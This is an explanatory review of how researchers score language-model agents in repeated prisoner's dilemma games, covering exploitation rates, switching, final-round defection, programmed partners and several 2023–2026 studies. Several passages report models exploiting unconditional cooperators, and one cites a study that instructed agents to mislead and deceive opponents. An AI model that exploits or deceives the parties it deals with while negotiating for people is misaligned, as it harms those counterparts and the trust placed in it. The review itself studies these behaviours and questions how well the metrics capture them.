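# Measuring exploitation, action switching and final-round defection by AI agents in repeated games

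## Repeated games and the three measurements

In a repeated game, the same players play several times in a row, each seeing what the other did before choosing again. Researchers have used such games since the 1950s to study when people help one another and when they take advantage. More recently, they have put AI agents into the same games. Most of these agents are language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. Testing them has practical value because companies have begun to let such programs buy, sell and negotiate on people's behalf, sometimes with another program.

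Researchers use the record of moves in a repeated game to score how an agent plays. Three common scores are how often the agent acts selfishly towards a cooperating partner, how often it changes its action from one round to the next, and whether it turns selfish in the last round. These are easy to compute by hand for a ten-round game but harder to interpret, because the same number can result from the agent's own tendencies, its partner's play, a line in its instructions or a fault in the software that records the moves.

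### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Each chooses between two actions, cooperate (C) and defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs in points, with the agent's points first and the partner's second:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

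Game theorists give each payoff a letter. T, the temptation, is the 5 points for defecting on a cooperator. R, the reward, is the 3 points for mutual cooperation. P, the punishment, is the 1 point for mutual defection, and S, the sucker's payoff, is the 0 points for cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

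In a repeated game, two players could take turns defecting on each other, and each would average (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5 points a round. With these payoffs, both do better by cooperating every round, since each would then earn 3 points a round.

The game originated with Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it one hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician John Nash commented on their draft report and distinguished a game with a fixed number of rounds from one that may go on indefinitely. The meaning of final-round defection depends on that distinction.

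### How a language model plays

In every round, the experimenter's software sends the language model a text prompt and reads an action from its reply. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Each prompt had three parts: the rules (the points for each combination of choices and the number of rounds), a list of both players' choices in every round so far, and a question asking for this round's choice. Affonso labelled the two actions with neutral letters, such as J and F, because the words "cooperate" and "defect" might push a model towards one of them, and drew new letters for each game.

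The layout follows *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), in which the software sent the prompt to two models, added their answers and scores to the history, and repeated the cycle ten times. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead put the rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and sent the history in a new message at each step. The model replied to each message with a single C or D.

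The history in the prompt is the model's only access to earlier rounds, so its length matters. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) varied how many recent rounds the model could see. With a window of three rounds, a defection in round 4 is no longer in the prompt by round 8, so a model that appears to forgive it may simply have no record of it.

The goal stated in the prompt also affects how often agents defect. In *Nicer Than Humans*, the system prompt told agents to get the most points in the long run. *Skill Issue* (2026) used the same four payoffs over ten rounds, but the player with the higher total wins. Under that rule, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both tie the round, and a player can gain a lead only by defecting against a cooperator. Defecting therefore never puts a player behind in a round and may well put it ahead, so a high defection rate partly reflects agents following instructions.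 This is even clearer in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), which instructed some agents to mislead and deceive the opponent for their own benefit.

The software that runs the game can also make the recorded actions differ from the ones the model chose. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube programmed theirs to reverse each chosen action with a probability of 10 per cent, to imitate accidental moves. An agent that chose cooperation in every round would appear to defect in about one round in ten, unless the researcher scored the intended actions. When some programs cannot read a model's reply, they record a fallback action, a fixed move that the model never chose.

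### Partners that follow a fixed rule

When two language models play each other, each one's moves depend on the other's, and it is hard to tell who started what. Experimenters often replace one of them with a programmed partner, an opponent that follows a fixed rule. Four rules come up most often:

- Always cooperate plays C in every round.
- Always defect plays D in every round.
- Tit-for-tat plays C in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last action.
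- Grim trigger plays C until the other player defects once, and D for the rest of the game.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested four models in ten-round games against tit-for-tat, the two unconditional rules and a partner that chose at random. Affonso's set of 13 rules for the prisoner's dilemma also includes grim trigger. Tit-for-tat became famous after the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists in the early 1980s to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It won that tournament and then a second one against 62 rivals whose authors all knew the first result.

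These rules respond to defection very differently. Always cooperate never retaliates, so a player who defects in all ten rounds collects 50 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. Tit-for-tat responds to a defection by defecting in the next round, and returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does. Grim trigger defects in every round after the other player's first defection. An agent that knows its partner's rule and the number of rounds, and simply maximises its points, defects ten times against always cooperate. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, for 32 points. The same agent therefore has a defection rate against a cooperating partner of 100 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the other two.

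### Known, hidden and random horizons

The horizon is the number of rounds. It is known if the experimenter has told the players, as Affonso did by stating the total in the rules. When the horizon is known, a classic argument called backward induction, which starts from the last round, supports defecting from the first.

Suppose both players know that there are ten rounds. Nothing follows round 10, so neither player can be rewarded or punished later for their choice. The round is an ordinary one-off prisoner's dilemma, so both players defect and get 1 point each.

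In round 9, both players can work out that round 10 will bring them 1 point each, whatever they do now. Adding that point to the payoffs of round 9 turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 6, 4, 2 and 1. The order is the same, so defection still scores more against either action of the partner. In round 8, the remaining rounds add 2 points, and the payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2, still in the same order. By round 1, the remaining rounds add 9 points, and the payoffs are 14, 12, 10 and 9. Two players who reason like this defect in all ten rounds and finish with 10 points each, whereas full cooperation would have given them 30 each.

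Defecting in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other from every point the game could reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument holds even if the players share only the knowledge of an upper limit on the game's length, since they can work back from that limit.

But the backward induction argument rests on strong assumptions. Each player must be rational, must be sure that the other is, must be sure that the other is sure, and so on. Each must also keep believing this after eight rounds of cooperation, which such players should not have produced. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three co-authors showed that if a player thinks there is some chance that the partner follows tit-for-tat, two rational players can cooperate until close to the end. People do often cooperate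 for most of a game whose end they know. If the partner is in fact a tit-for-tat program, following the induction and defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32.

In a game with a hidden horizon, the experimenter fixes the number of rounds but does not tell the players, so they have no known last round from which to start backward induction. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran ten-round games this way. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, ran fifteen rounds with a prompt that showed the current round number but not the total. They first compared their models' cooperation with the prediction that players defect in every round, but withdrew the comparison in a corrected version because that prediction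 does not fit a game of unknown length. A model might still guess a likely length, such as ten rounds, and the record of moves would not show whether it had.

In a game with a random horizon, play continues after each round with some probability p. Cooperation can then earn more than defection, because there is always a chance of another round in which the partner can punish a defection. If p is 70 per cent and the partner follows grim trigger, the game will last another 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.33 rounds on average, counting the present one. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 3 × 3.33 = 10 points. Defecting now earns 5 points, followed by 1 point in each of the remaining 2.33 rounds, for a total of 7.33. With these payoffs, cooperation does better against grim trigger whenever p is above one half. Tit-for-tat punishes defection less severely, so p has to exceed two thirds for cooperation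 to do better against it.

This holds beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a donation game in which a donor pays a cost c to give a stranger a larger benefit b. They proved that self-interested players never donate when the last round is known. If the game never ends and everyone can see who has donated, giving can persist as long as players value the next round at least c/b as much as the current one, though universal defection remains an equilibrium in endless games too.

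The rules the experimenter gives the players may also differ from those the software follows. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube stated a 70 per cent chance of continuation in the prompt, but all their games lasted 30 rounds. With that chance of continuation, only about one game in 31,000 would reach round 30. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) also used 30 rounds, with a prompt that mentioned only a good chance of another round. Because only the experimenter knows that round 30 is the last, an agent's defection in that round cannot be a response to the game ending.

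### The formulas

The exploitation rate is the share of opportunities that the agent took:

exploitation rate = (rounds in which the agent defects and the partner cooperates) ÷ (rounds in which the partner cooperates)

The exploitation measure doesn't account for intent, although its name suggests that it does. Both players choose at the same time, so an agent that defects because it expects its partner to defect counts as an exploiter if the partner cooperates. So does an agent that is retaliating for a defection in the previous round.

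Unprovoked defection removes the second of these cases by looking only at rounds that follow mutual cooperation:

unprovoked defection = (defections in the round after mutual cooperation) ÷ (rounds that follow mutual cooperation)

Several studies compute the rate of unprovoked defection, or something close to it, under other names. Jung and colleagues report how often an agent cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and one minus their figure for mutual cooperation is the rate of unprovoked defection. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens* (2025) counts "uncalled defections". The rate is undefined for an agent that defects from the start, because that agent never reaches mutual cooperation, though few people would call it harmless.

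The switching rate compares the agent with its own past:

switching rate = (rounds in which the agent's action differs from its previous action) ÷ (number of rounds − 1)

The formula subtracts one because the first round has no predecessor, so ten rounds contain nine chances to switch. Lorè and colleagues use this formula and note that it treats the two actions alike, so an agent that always defects and an agent that always cooperates both score zero. They also note that a switch may be a sensible reply to a change in the partner's behaviour.

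The final-round drop takes cooperation just before the end and subtracts cooperation at the end:

final-round drop = (cooperation rate in the next-to-last round) − (cooperation rate in the last round)

Affonso calls the change between rounds 9 and 10 the endgame effect. In a single game the drop in cooperation can only be 1, 0 or −1, so researchers average it over many games. An agent that carried backward induction all the way through would defect in both rounds, so its drop would be zero, the same as that of an agent that cooperates to the end. A large drop is a sign only that the agent cooperated while more rounds remained and stopped in the last one.

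### A ten-round game, worked through

Here is a game with a known horizon of ten rounds between an agent and a tit-for-tat partner.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | D |
| Partner's action | C | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| Agent's points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
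| Partner's points | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The partner cooperates in every round except round 5. The agent defects in two of those nine rounds, 4 and 10, so its exploitation rate is 2/9, or 22 per cent. Both players cooperate in rounds 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The agent defects in two of the seven rounds that directly follow these, so its unprovoked defection rate is 2/7. It changes its action going into rounds 4, 5 and 10, so its switching rate is 3/9. It cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10, so its final-round drop is 1.

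The agent ends with 31 points and the partner with 26, whereas full cooperation would have given each of them 30. The agent's defection in round 4 earned it 5 points, but the partner defected in reply in round 5 and the agent earned 0. Cooperation in both rounds would have earned each of them 6 points, so this defection left each of them 1 point worse off. The defection in round 10 earned the agent 5 points instead of 3 and lowered the partner's score by 3, with no round left for a reply. The exploitation rate gives the two defections equal weight, even though only the second raised the agent's total.

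The formulas also apply to the partner. Tit-for-tat defects in round 5 while the agent cooperates, so it has an exploitation rate of 1/8 even though it only copies the agent's previous action. Its unprovoked defection is zero. Its switching rate is 2/9, and both switches are copies. Jung and colleagues use a related score, the agent's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the partner alone has defected. They read a low or negative value as a failure to withhold cooperation after being exploited. The agent here cooperates in five of the seven rounds after mutual cooperation and in the single round after the partner's lone defection, so its score is 5/7 − 1 = −2/7. But the partner's lone defection was a reprisal for the agent's own defection, and the agent's return to cooperation restored the 3 points a round.

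How much the partner contributes becomes clear if the agent's ten actions stay fixed and only the partner's rule changes:

| Partner's rule | Exploitation rate | Unprovoked defection | Switching rate | Final-round drop | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2/9 | 2/7 | 3/9 | 1 | 31 |
| Grim trigger | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/9 | 1 | 15 |
| Always cooperate | 2/10 | 2/8 | 3/9 | 1 | 34 |
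| Always defect | undefined | undefined | 3/9 | 1 | 2 |

Against grim trigger, the agent has the highest exploitation rate of the four and fewer than half the points it made against tit-for-tat, because the partner stopped cooperating after round 4 and left only four rounds to count. Against always defect, no rounds count because the partner never cooperates. The switching rate and the final-round drop are the same for every partner only because the example holds the agent's actions fixed. A real agent would see different histories in its prompt and might well act differently, and then every column would depend on the partner.

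The scores also depend on one another because the defection in round 10 counts toward all of them. It is a defection against a cooperating partner, an unprovoked defection, a change of action and a final-round drop. Without round 10, the exploitation rate falls from 2/9 to 1/8, unprovoked defection from 2/7 to 1/6 and the switching rate from 3/9 to 2/8. An agent that cooperated nine times and defected only in the last round would have a positive score on every measure. If a study found that models with a large final-round drop also exploit and switch more, some of that correlation would come from counting the same defection in each measure. Computing exploitation and switching without the last round removes this overlap.

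Another difficulty is that the defection in round 4 could have several causes. The agent may have been testing whether the partner would retaliate. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could have produced a C on another run. The instructions may have rewarded a lead over the partner, or the software may have reversed the action or filled in a move for a reply it could not read. The recorded move would be D in every case. So for every experiment that reports one of these numbers, the question is how much of the result is due to the agent and how much to the partner, the instructions or the software.

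## How models treat programmed partners

An experimenter who programs the partner knows how it would have replied to any move, which removes one unknown from an exploitation rate. The agent's behavior still needs a more detailed description than a single percentage. In *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah described a player by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The notation used here lists the player's own action first in that outcome, so p(C|CD) is the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and the partner defected.

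For the ten-round game against tit-for-tat in the previous section, the agent's four probabilities are:

| Previous round (agent, partner) | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | p(C\|CC) | 5/7 |
| Only the partner defected | p(C\|CD) | 1/1 |
| Only the agent defected | p(C\|DC) | 1/1 |
| Both defected | p(C\|DD) | undefined |

The rate of unprovoked defection is 1 − p(C|CC), which is 2/7 here. The other three probabilities separate kinds of defection that the exploitation rate combines. A low p(C|CD) means the agent retaliates when only the partner defected. A low p(C|DC) means it keeps defecting against a partner that cooperated, and a low p(C|DD) means it rarely tries to end mutual defection. Any of these defections raises the exploitation rate if the partner cooperates in the same round.

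In *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation*, people who played repeatedly with one partner were, on average, more likely to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, p(C|CC), than after any of the other three outcomes.

### Early tests of GPT-4 and Llama

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against each of three programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with the third program after that single defection, so its exploitation rate was 9/9. Its rate of unprovoked defection was undefined because no round ended in mutual cooperation. GPT-4's defection in round 2 was ordinary retaliation, but it was still defecting in round 10, after its partner had cooperated eight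 times in a row. Neither rate shows this change from retaliation to persistent defection, but p(C|DC), which was zero, does.

The result depended on what GPT-4 was told about its partner. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that earns 1 + 9 × 5 = 46 points, the most possible against this partner. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. They concede, in the 2025 journal version as well, that defection can be the best choice for a player who knows the length of the game and knows that the partner will always cooperate.

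In *Nicer Than Humans*, Nicoló Fontana and colleagues ran 100-round games with Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5. Each partner cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent, and they repeated each game 100 times. Their "troublemaking" score is close to unprovoked defection but has a wider denominator. It counts every defection that follows a cooperative move by the partner, whatever the agent did in that round, and also counts a defection in round 1. An agent that always defects against a partner that always cooperates therefore scores 100 per cent for troublemaking, while its unprovoked defection is undefined.

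Llama3 cooperated almost 100 per cent of the time with a partner that always cooperated, but in under 30 per cent of rounds with every partner that sometimes defected, even if the partner nearly always cooperated. Fontana and colleagues call this behaviour exploitative. However, a partner that chooses at random does not respond to the agent's moves, so defecting does not reduce the agent's later earnings. Against a partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, defecting earns an average of 5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.6 points a round, and cooperating earns 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Llama3 was prompted to earn the most points in the long run. It roughly followed that instruction against the random partners, but gave up 2 points a round by cooperating with the partner that always cooperated, which it could have exploited without risk.

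### Partners that extort and partners that give

In the single-partner part of their SODE benchmark, Jung and colleagues used four programs that respond to the agent. Unlike random partners, these programs can be used to test whether an agent adjusts to a partner that responds to it. Two are extortionate: they cooperate just often enough to make the agent's cooperation worthwhile, and they take more than half of the gains. The other two are generous and let the agent come out level or ahead. In the first round, the extortionate programs defect and the generous ones cooperate. After that, each program cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round.

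The table gives each program's chance of cooperating after each outcome. The last two columns, calculated from those chances, show the average points per round an agent would earn in a long game by always cooperating or always defecting.

| Partner | After both cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After only the agent defected | After both defected | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
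|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 69% | 54% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 86% | 79% | 0% | 0% | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 100% | 100% | 8% | 15% | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Strong generosity | 100% | 100% | 18% | 36% | 3.00 | 2.23 |

Against strong extortion, for example, if an agent always cooperates, its partner cooperates in about 64 per cent of rounds. The agent earns 3 points in each of those rounds and none in the others, so it averages 1.91 points a round, while its partner averages 3.73. If the agent always defects, the partner never cooperates, and both get 1 point a round.

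Jung and colleagues tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-3-12b are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests without writing this text first. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

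The benchmark has two scores for these games. The partner gap is the cooperation rate with generous programs minus the rate with extortionate ones. The betrayal drop, calculated earlier for the ten-round game, is p(C|CC) − p(C|CD).

| Model | Partner gap | Betrayal drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
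| gemma-3-12b | +0.07 | +0.14 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models comply passively and are easy to exploit, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains and abandon cooperation. The results don't fully fit this division, since Olmo, a reasoning model, distinguished between the partners less than gemma did. A near-zero gap in cooperation rates between partners could come from an agent that cooperates with everyone or one that defects against everyone, so reports need to include the rates as well as the gap.

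The betrayal drop also limits how often each model could have defected without provocation. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, Qwen's drop of 0.93 requires p(C|CC) to be at least 0.93, so Qwen defected after at most 7 per cent of mutually cooperative rounds. Llama's drop of −0.28 requires p(C|CC) to be at most 0.72, so Llama defected after at least 28 per cent of them. By this measure, Llama, the supposedly compliant model, broke up cooperation without provocation more often than Qwen.

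Qwen's games against the extortionate programs nevertheless ended up close to mutual defection. These programs defect in the first round, and Qwen cooperated at most 7 per cent of the time after a round in which only its partner had defected. Once both players have defected, an extortionate program doesn't cooperate again until the agent does, so retaliation alone is enough to keep both players defecting.

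Some of Qwen's defections came instead from a calculation in its written reasoning. In the third round of one game, Qwen called the partner's chance of cooperating p, worked out that cooperation would earn 3p and defection 4p + 1, and defected because the second figure is always larger. This reasoning is correct for a partner that ignores the agent's moves, but these partners respond to them.

Jung and colleagues then reminded the models in the prompt that the move with the best immediate payoff may not produce the highest total over the game. Qwen's partner gap rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its betrayal drop barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91. Llama changed little on either measure, from −0.12 to −0.10 on the partner gap and from −0.28 to −0.18 on the betrayal drop. The effect on Qwen looks larger in the paper's summary table because its figures with the reminder are compared with the average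 of all three reasoning models without it, a gap of 0.29 and a drop of 0.49.

Jung and colleagues tested no people, so the human comparison comes from an earlier experiment. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students each played 60 rounds for money against one of the same four programs. The students cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and in 34.2 per cent with the extortionate ones. The partner gap was therefore about 0.34, close to DeepSeek's and well below Qwen's. But unlike the models, the students didn't know how long the game would last. They also didn't know that their partner was a computer.

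Hilbe and colleagues point out that, in theory, a player earns the most against any of the four programs by cooperating in every round. In a game of known length, however, an agent can still gain by defecting at the very end. The students who withheld cooperation from an extortionate program gave up money to reduce its earnings. Against strong extortion, each 10-point drop in a student's cooperation rate reduced the program's earnings by about 2.9 cents a round and the student's by 1.1 cents. More than half of the participants later said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

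A tit-for-tat player would do well on both SODE scores, but against strong extortion it would soon earn only about 1 point a round instead of 1.91. An agent that cooperated steadily with all four programs would earn more but have a partner gap of zero, which Jung and colleagues would read as a failure to resist exploitation. The partner gap therefore measures how closely an agent resembles people who punish unfairness, not how well it follows the instruction in the prompt, so a small gap need not be a mistake.

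### Does recognition come before exploitation?

Unlike the programs in SODE, Always cooperate gives an agent a good reason to keep defecting, because an agent that identifies it can score 5 points in every remaining round by defecting. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examined whether a model's written reasoning identifies such a partner before the model turns towards defection.

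A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 50 games against each of five partners: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a partner that chose at random. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and put the chance of another round at 70 per cent. In one game against always cooperate, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It scored 7 × 3 + 23 × 5 = 136 points and its partner 21, whereas full cooperation would have given them 90 each. The exploitation rate for this game is 23/30, or 77 per cent. The rate of unprovoked defection is only 1/7, because only the first defection followed one of the seven rounds of mutual cooperation.

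To follow the model's reasoning within a round, the researchers split its text into sentences and cut the text off after each one. At every cut, they asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five rules the partner was following, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They call the probability it gave to the partner's true rule the model's belief.

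In round 14 of one game, the first ten sentences of the model's reasoning mostly repeated the prompt, and the model leaned towards cooperation. In sentence 11, it noted that the opponent had cooperated in almost all rounds, and its belief that the opponent was playing always cooperate began to rise. This belief wavered while the model reread the history several times, then settled around sentence 34, when the model noted that the opponent had cooperated whatever it did. Within about five more sentences, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply, and it stayed high to the end.

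Across the games, changes in the model's belief about its partner predicted later changes in its inclination to defect or cooperate better than the reverse. This held for all five partners, and the difference was largest against always cooperate. In the median round against this partner, the belief reached its final value 40 per cent of the way through the text, and the choice of action settled 98 per cent of the way through. Before any reasoning, the model identified always cooperate in 2 per cent of rounds and gave defection a probability of 27 per cent. After the full text, these figures were 88 and 83 per cent. When it misidentified the partner in early rounds, it tended to cooperate, giving defection a probability of 10 to 20 per cent.

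In this model, recognising an unconditional cooperator usually preceded exploiting it. The prompt may partly explain that order, because it told the model to think first about what the opponent was likely to do and then about which action best served its own long-run interest. The paper also measured how the model's later predictions shifted when single sentences were removed. Removing sentence 11 in the round-14 example changed what followed, which is better evidence of influence than order alone. The paper describes the beliefs as guiding the decision but does not call them its only cause.

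The model often defected without recognising its partner's rule. After reasoning, it identified the random partner in only 26 per cent of rounds, but its probability of defecting was 87 per cent, slightly higher than against always cooperate. Against grim trigger, it identified the rule in 21 per cent of rounds, and its probability of defecting rose from 63 per cent in the first ten rounds to 93 per cent in the last ten. Against tit-for-tat, where cooperation yields the highest payoff, it rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Much of the defection against always cooperate therefore looks like a general drift towards defection, though it would have looked like a response to an easy victim if no other partners had been tested.

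Before its first defection, the model also could not have told whether its partner was playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because all three behave identically as long as the agent cooperates. Only a defection can distinguish them, and against grim trigger it ends the partner's cooperation for the rest of the game. In sentence 34, the model could cite the partner's cooperation "regardless of my choice" only because it had already defected. Within a round, the model's belief about its partner came before its choice, but over a whole game it had to exploit the partner at least once before it had good evidence that doing so was safe.

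### Expectation, retaliation and instructions

Because the players choose simultaneously, the moves alone don't show which of these defections were attempts to take advantage and which were precautions against a defection that never came. *Tracking Representations* reports that words such as "exploit" and "exploited" were among the concepts decoded from the model's internal activity, often in rounds where its written reasoning never used them. In the tit-for-tat game the paper examines most closely, though, these words reflected a concern that the partner was exploiting the model.

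Asking the model to predict its partner's move before each of its own would separate some of these cases. Researchers can also tell the model its partner's rule, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) told people that they were playing robots that follow grim trigger. A player who knows the partner's rule and still defects cannot be guarding against an unexpected defection, though some may defect because they expect the game to end soon.

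Retaliation inflates the exploitation score in another way when actions take effect late. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), two agents could change their action every second for a minute, but each change took effect only after a delay. Any moment when one agent was cooperating and the other defecting counted as exploitation. This was more common with delays of 5 or 10 seconds than with none. In one case, an agent read its partner's failure to retaliate as patience and defected again, which is exploitation in the ordinary sense. But the paper attributes much of the increase to chains in which one agent defected and the other retaliated. By the time the retaliation took effect, the first agent had often returned to cooperation, so the retaliation counted as exploitation too.

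Conditioning on the game's history mostly separates unprovoked defection from retaliation. Measures of unprovoked defection exclude retaliation, which p(C|CD) captures separately as the probability that an agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected. Affonso splits cooperation only by the partner's last action, which detects reciprocity but combines rounds that follow mutual cooperation with rounds that follow the agent's defection against a cooperator. To identify a first strike, researchers need to record who defected first in the whole game, as Fontana and colleagues do with a score they call "nice". All three models they tested usually avoided defecting first, including Llama3, which rarely returned to cooperation once it had started defecting.

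Tests also need several types of partner, because a move that exploits one partner may be self-defence against another. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) matched language models with 240 established strategies. It also had partners switch strategy during a game, and the models adjusted within a few rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran tournaments that included rules such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did very badly among hostile opponents. If every partner had been cooperative, the OpenAI models would have looked simply better behaved, and the Gemini models' exploitation would have stayed hidden if all the partners had been hostile.

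Defecting in every round scores highest against a partner that always cooperates, so a model that does this when told to maximise its points has followed the instruction correctly. SODE, *Nicer Than Humans* and the belief-tracking study all gave the model a goal of this kind. Their results show how well the models pursued points against different partners, and a high exploitation rate under such a prompt is weak evidence of a selfish disposition.

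Varying the goal would help to show whether a model defects because of its instructions. Suppose one prompt asks for the most points for the agent and another asks for the most points for both players together. Against always cooperate, a round of mutual cooperation produces 6 points in total and a defection by the agent produces 5, so the second goal calls for cooperation. A model that defects only under the first goal is doing as it was asked. If it defects under both, it has either misunderstood the game or has a tendency that the instructions don't override. Experimenters need to run the comparison separately for each model, because the same wording can affect models differently. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found that identical instructions to be "rational" had opposite effects in different model families.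 Where the players have made an agreement, a defection may also break a promise, which the exploitation rate alone doesn't measure.

### The shrinking denominator

Retaliation also changes how many rounds there are to count. An agent that defects in all ten rounds has these results:

| Partner | Rounds in which the partner cooperated | Exploitation rate | Agent's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
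| Always cooperate | 10 | 10/10 | 50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/1 | 14 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1/1 | 14 | 9 |
| Always defect | 0 | undefined | 10 | 10 |

The rate is 100 per cent in the first three rows, but compared with mutual cooperation, the always cooperate program loses 30 points and grim trigger loses 21. Nearly all of those 21 points are lost in the mutual defection that follows grim trigger's retaliation. In SODE's 30-round games, an extortionate program would never cooperate with the same agent, while the strongly generous one would cooperate in about ten rounds.

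Averaging the rates across partners makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent always defects against grim trigger (1/1) and always cooperates with a partner that always cooperates (0/10). The mean of the two rates is 50 per cent, while pooling the rounds gives 1/11, or 9 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the mean gives one round against grim trigger as much weight as ten rounds against the other partner. If a paper reports only a percentage, readers can't tell which method it used.

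Every rate should appear with the number of opportunities behind it, separately for each partner. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, an experiment on people, the probability of cooperation after mutual cooperation could be calculated for 110 of 123 combinations of player and opponent, but the probability after a lone defection by the opponent could be calculated for only 67. The missing cases are unlikely to be random. For example, an agent that defects from round 1 onwards has no rate of unprovoked defection, so the average leaves out its games and describes only agents that cooperated at least once.

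## Broken contracts and promises

In a basic prisoner's dilemma, the players make no agreement, so an agent that defects breaks no promise, and its choice looks like a betrayal only because of the payoffs. When players do have an agreement, researchers can check each move against its terms. In 2026, researchers tested language models in two such settings, one with a business contract and the other with announcements that players made before they acted.

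### A catering contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulated deal between a customer and a supplier. In its main version, the supplier is a caterer who makes pizza, pasta and soup from three ingredients. The two sides first negotiate in plain English for up to 50 rounds. Their contract must state the price of each dish, the number of dishes due in each delivery week and the amount due in each payment week.

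They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the supplier cooks and delivers in the five even-numbered ones. Neither side can send messages, renegotiate or get a refund during this stage. The customer's score is the money it has left plus the value it places on the dishes it received, and the supplier's score is its income minus the cost of ingredients. Each model was prompted to maximise its own score.

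The supplier has a harder job than the customer, who only has to decide how much to pay. In four of the six versions of the environment, ingredient prices vary at random, part of each order may fail to arrive and stock can spoil.

Sajja and colleagues generated the 180 contracts on which they scored performance, so that negotiating skill would not affect the results. The prompt falsely presented each contract as one the model had negotiated. A breach here therefore means that the model failed to do what a contract required, though it had never agreed to that contract.

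The models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, played against programs that follow fixed rules:

- The rational complier keeps to the contract whatever the other side does, and earns as much as it can within those limits.
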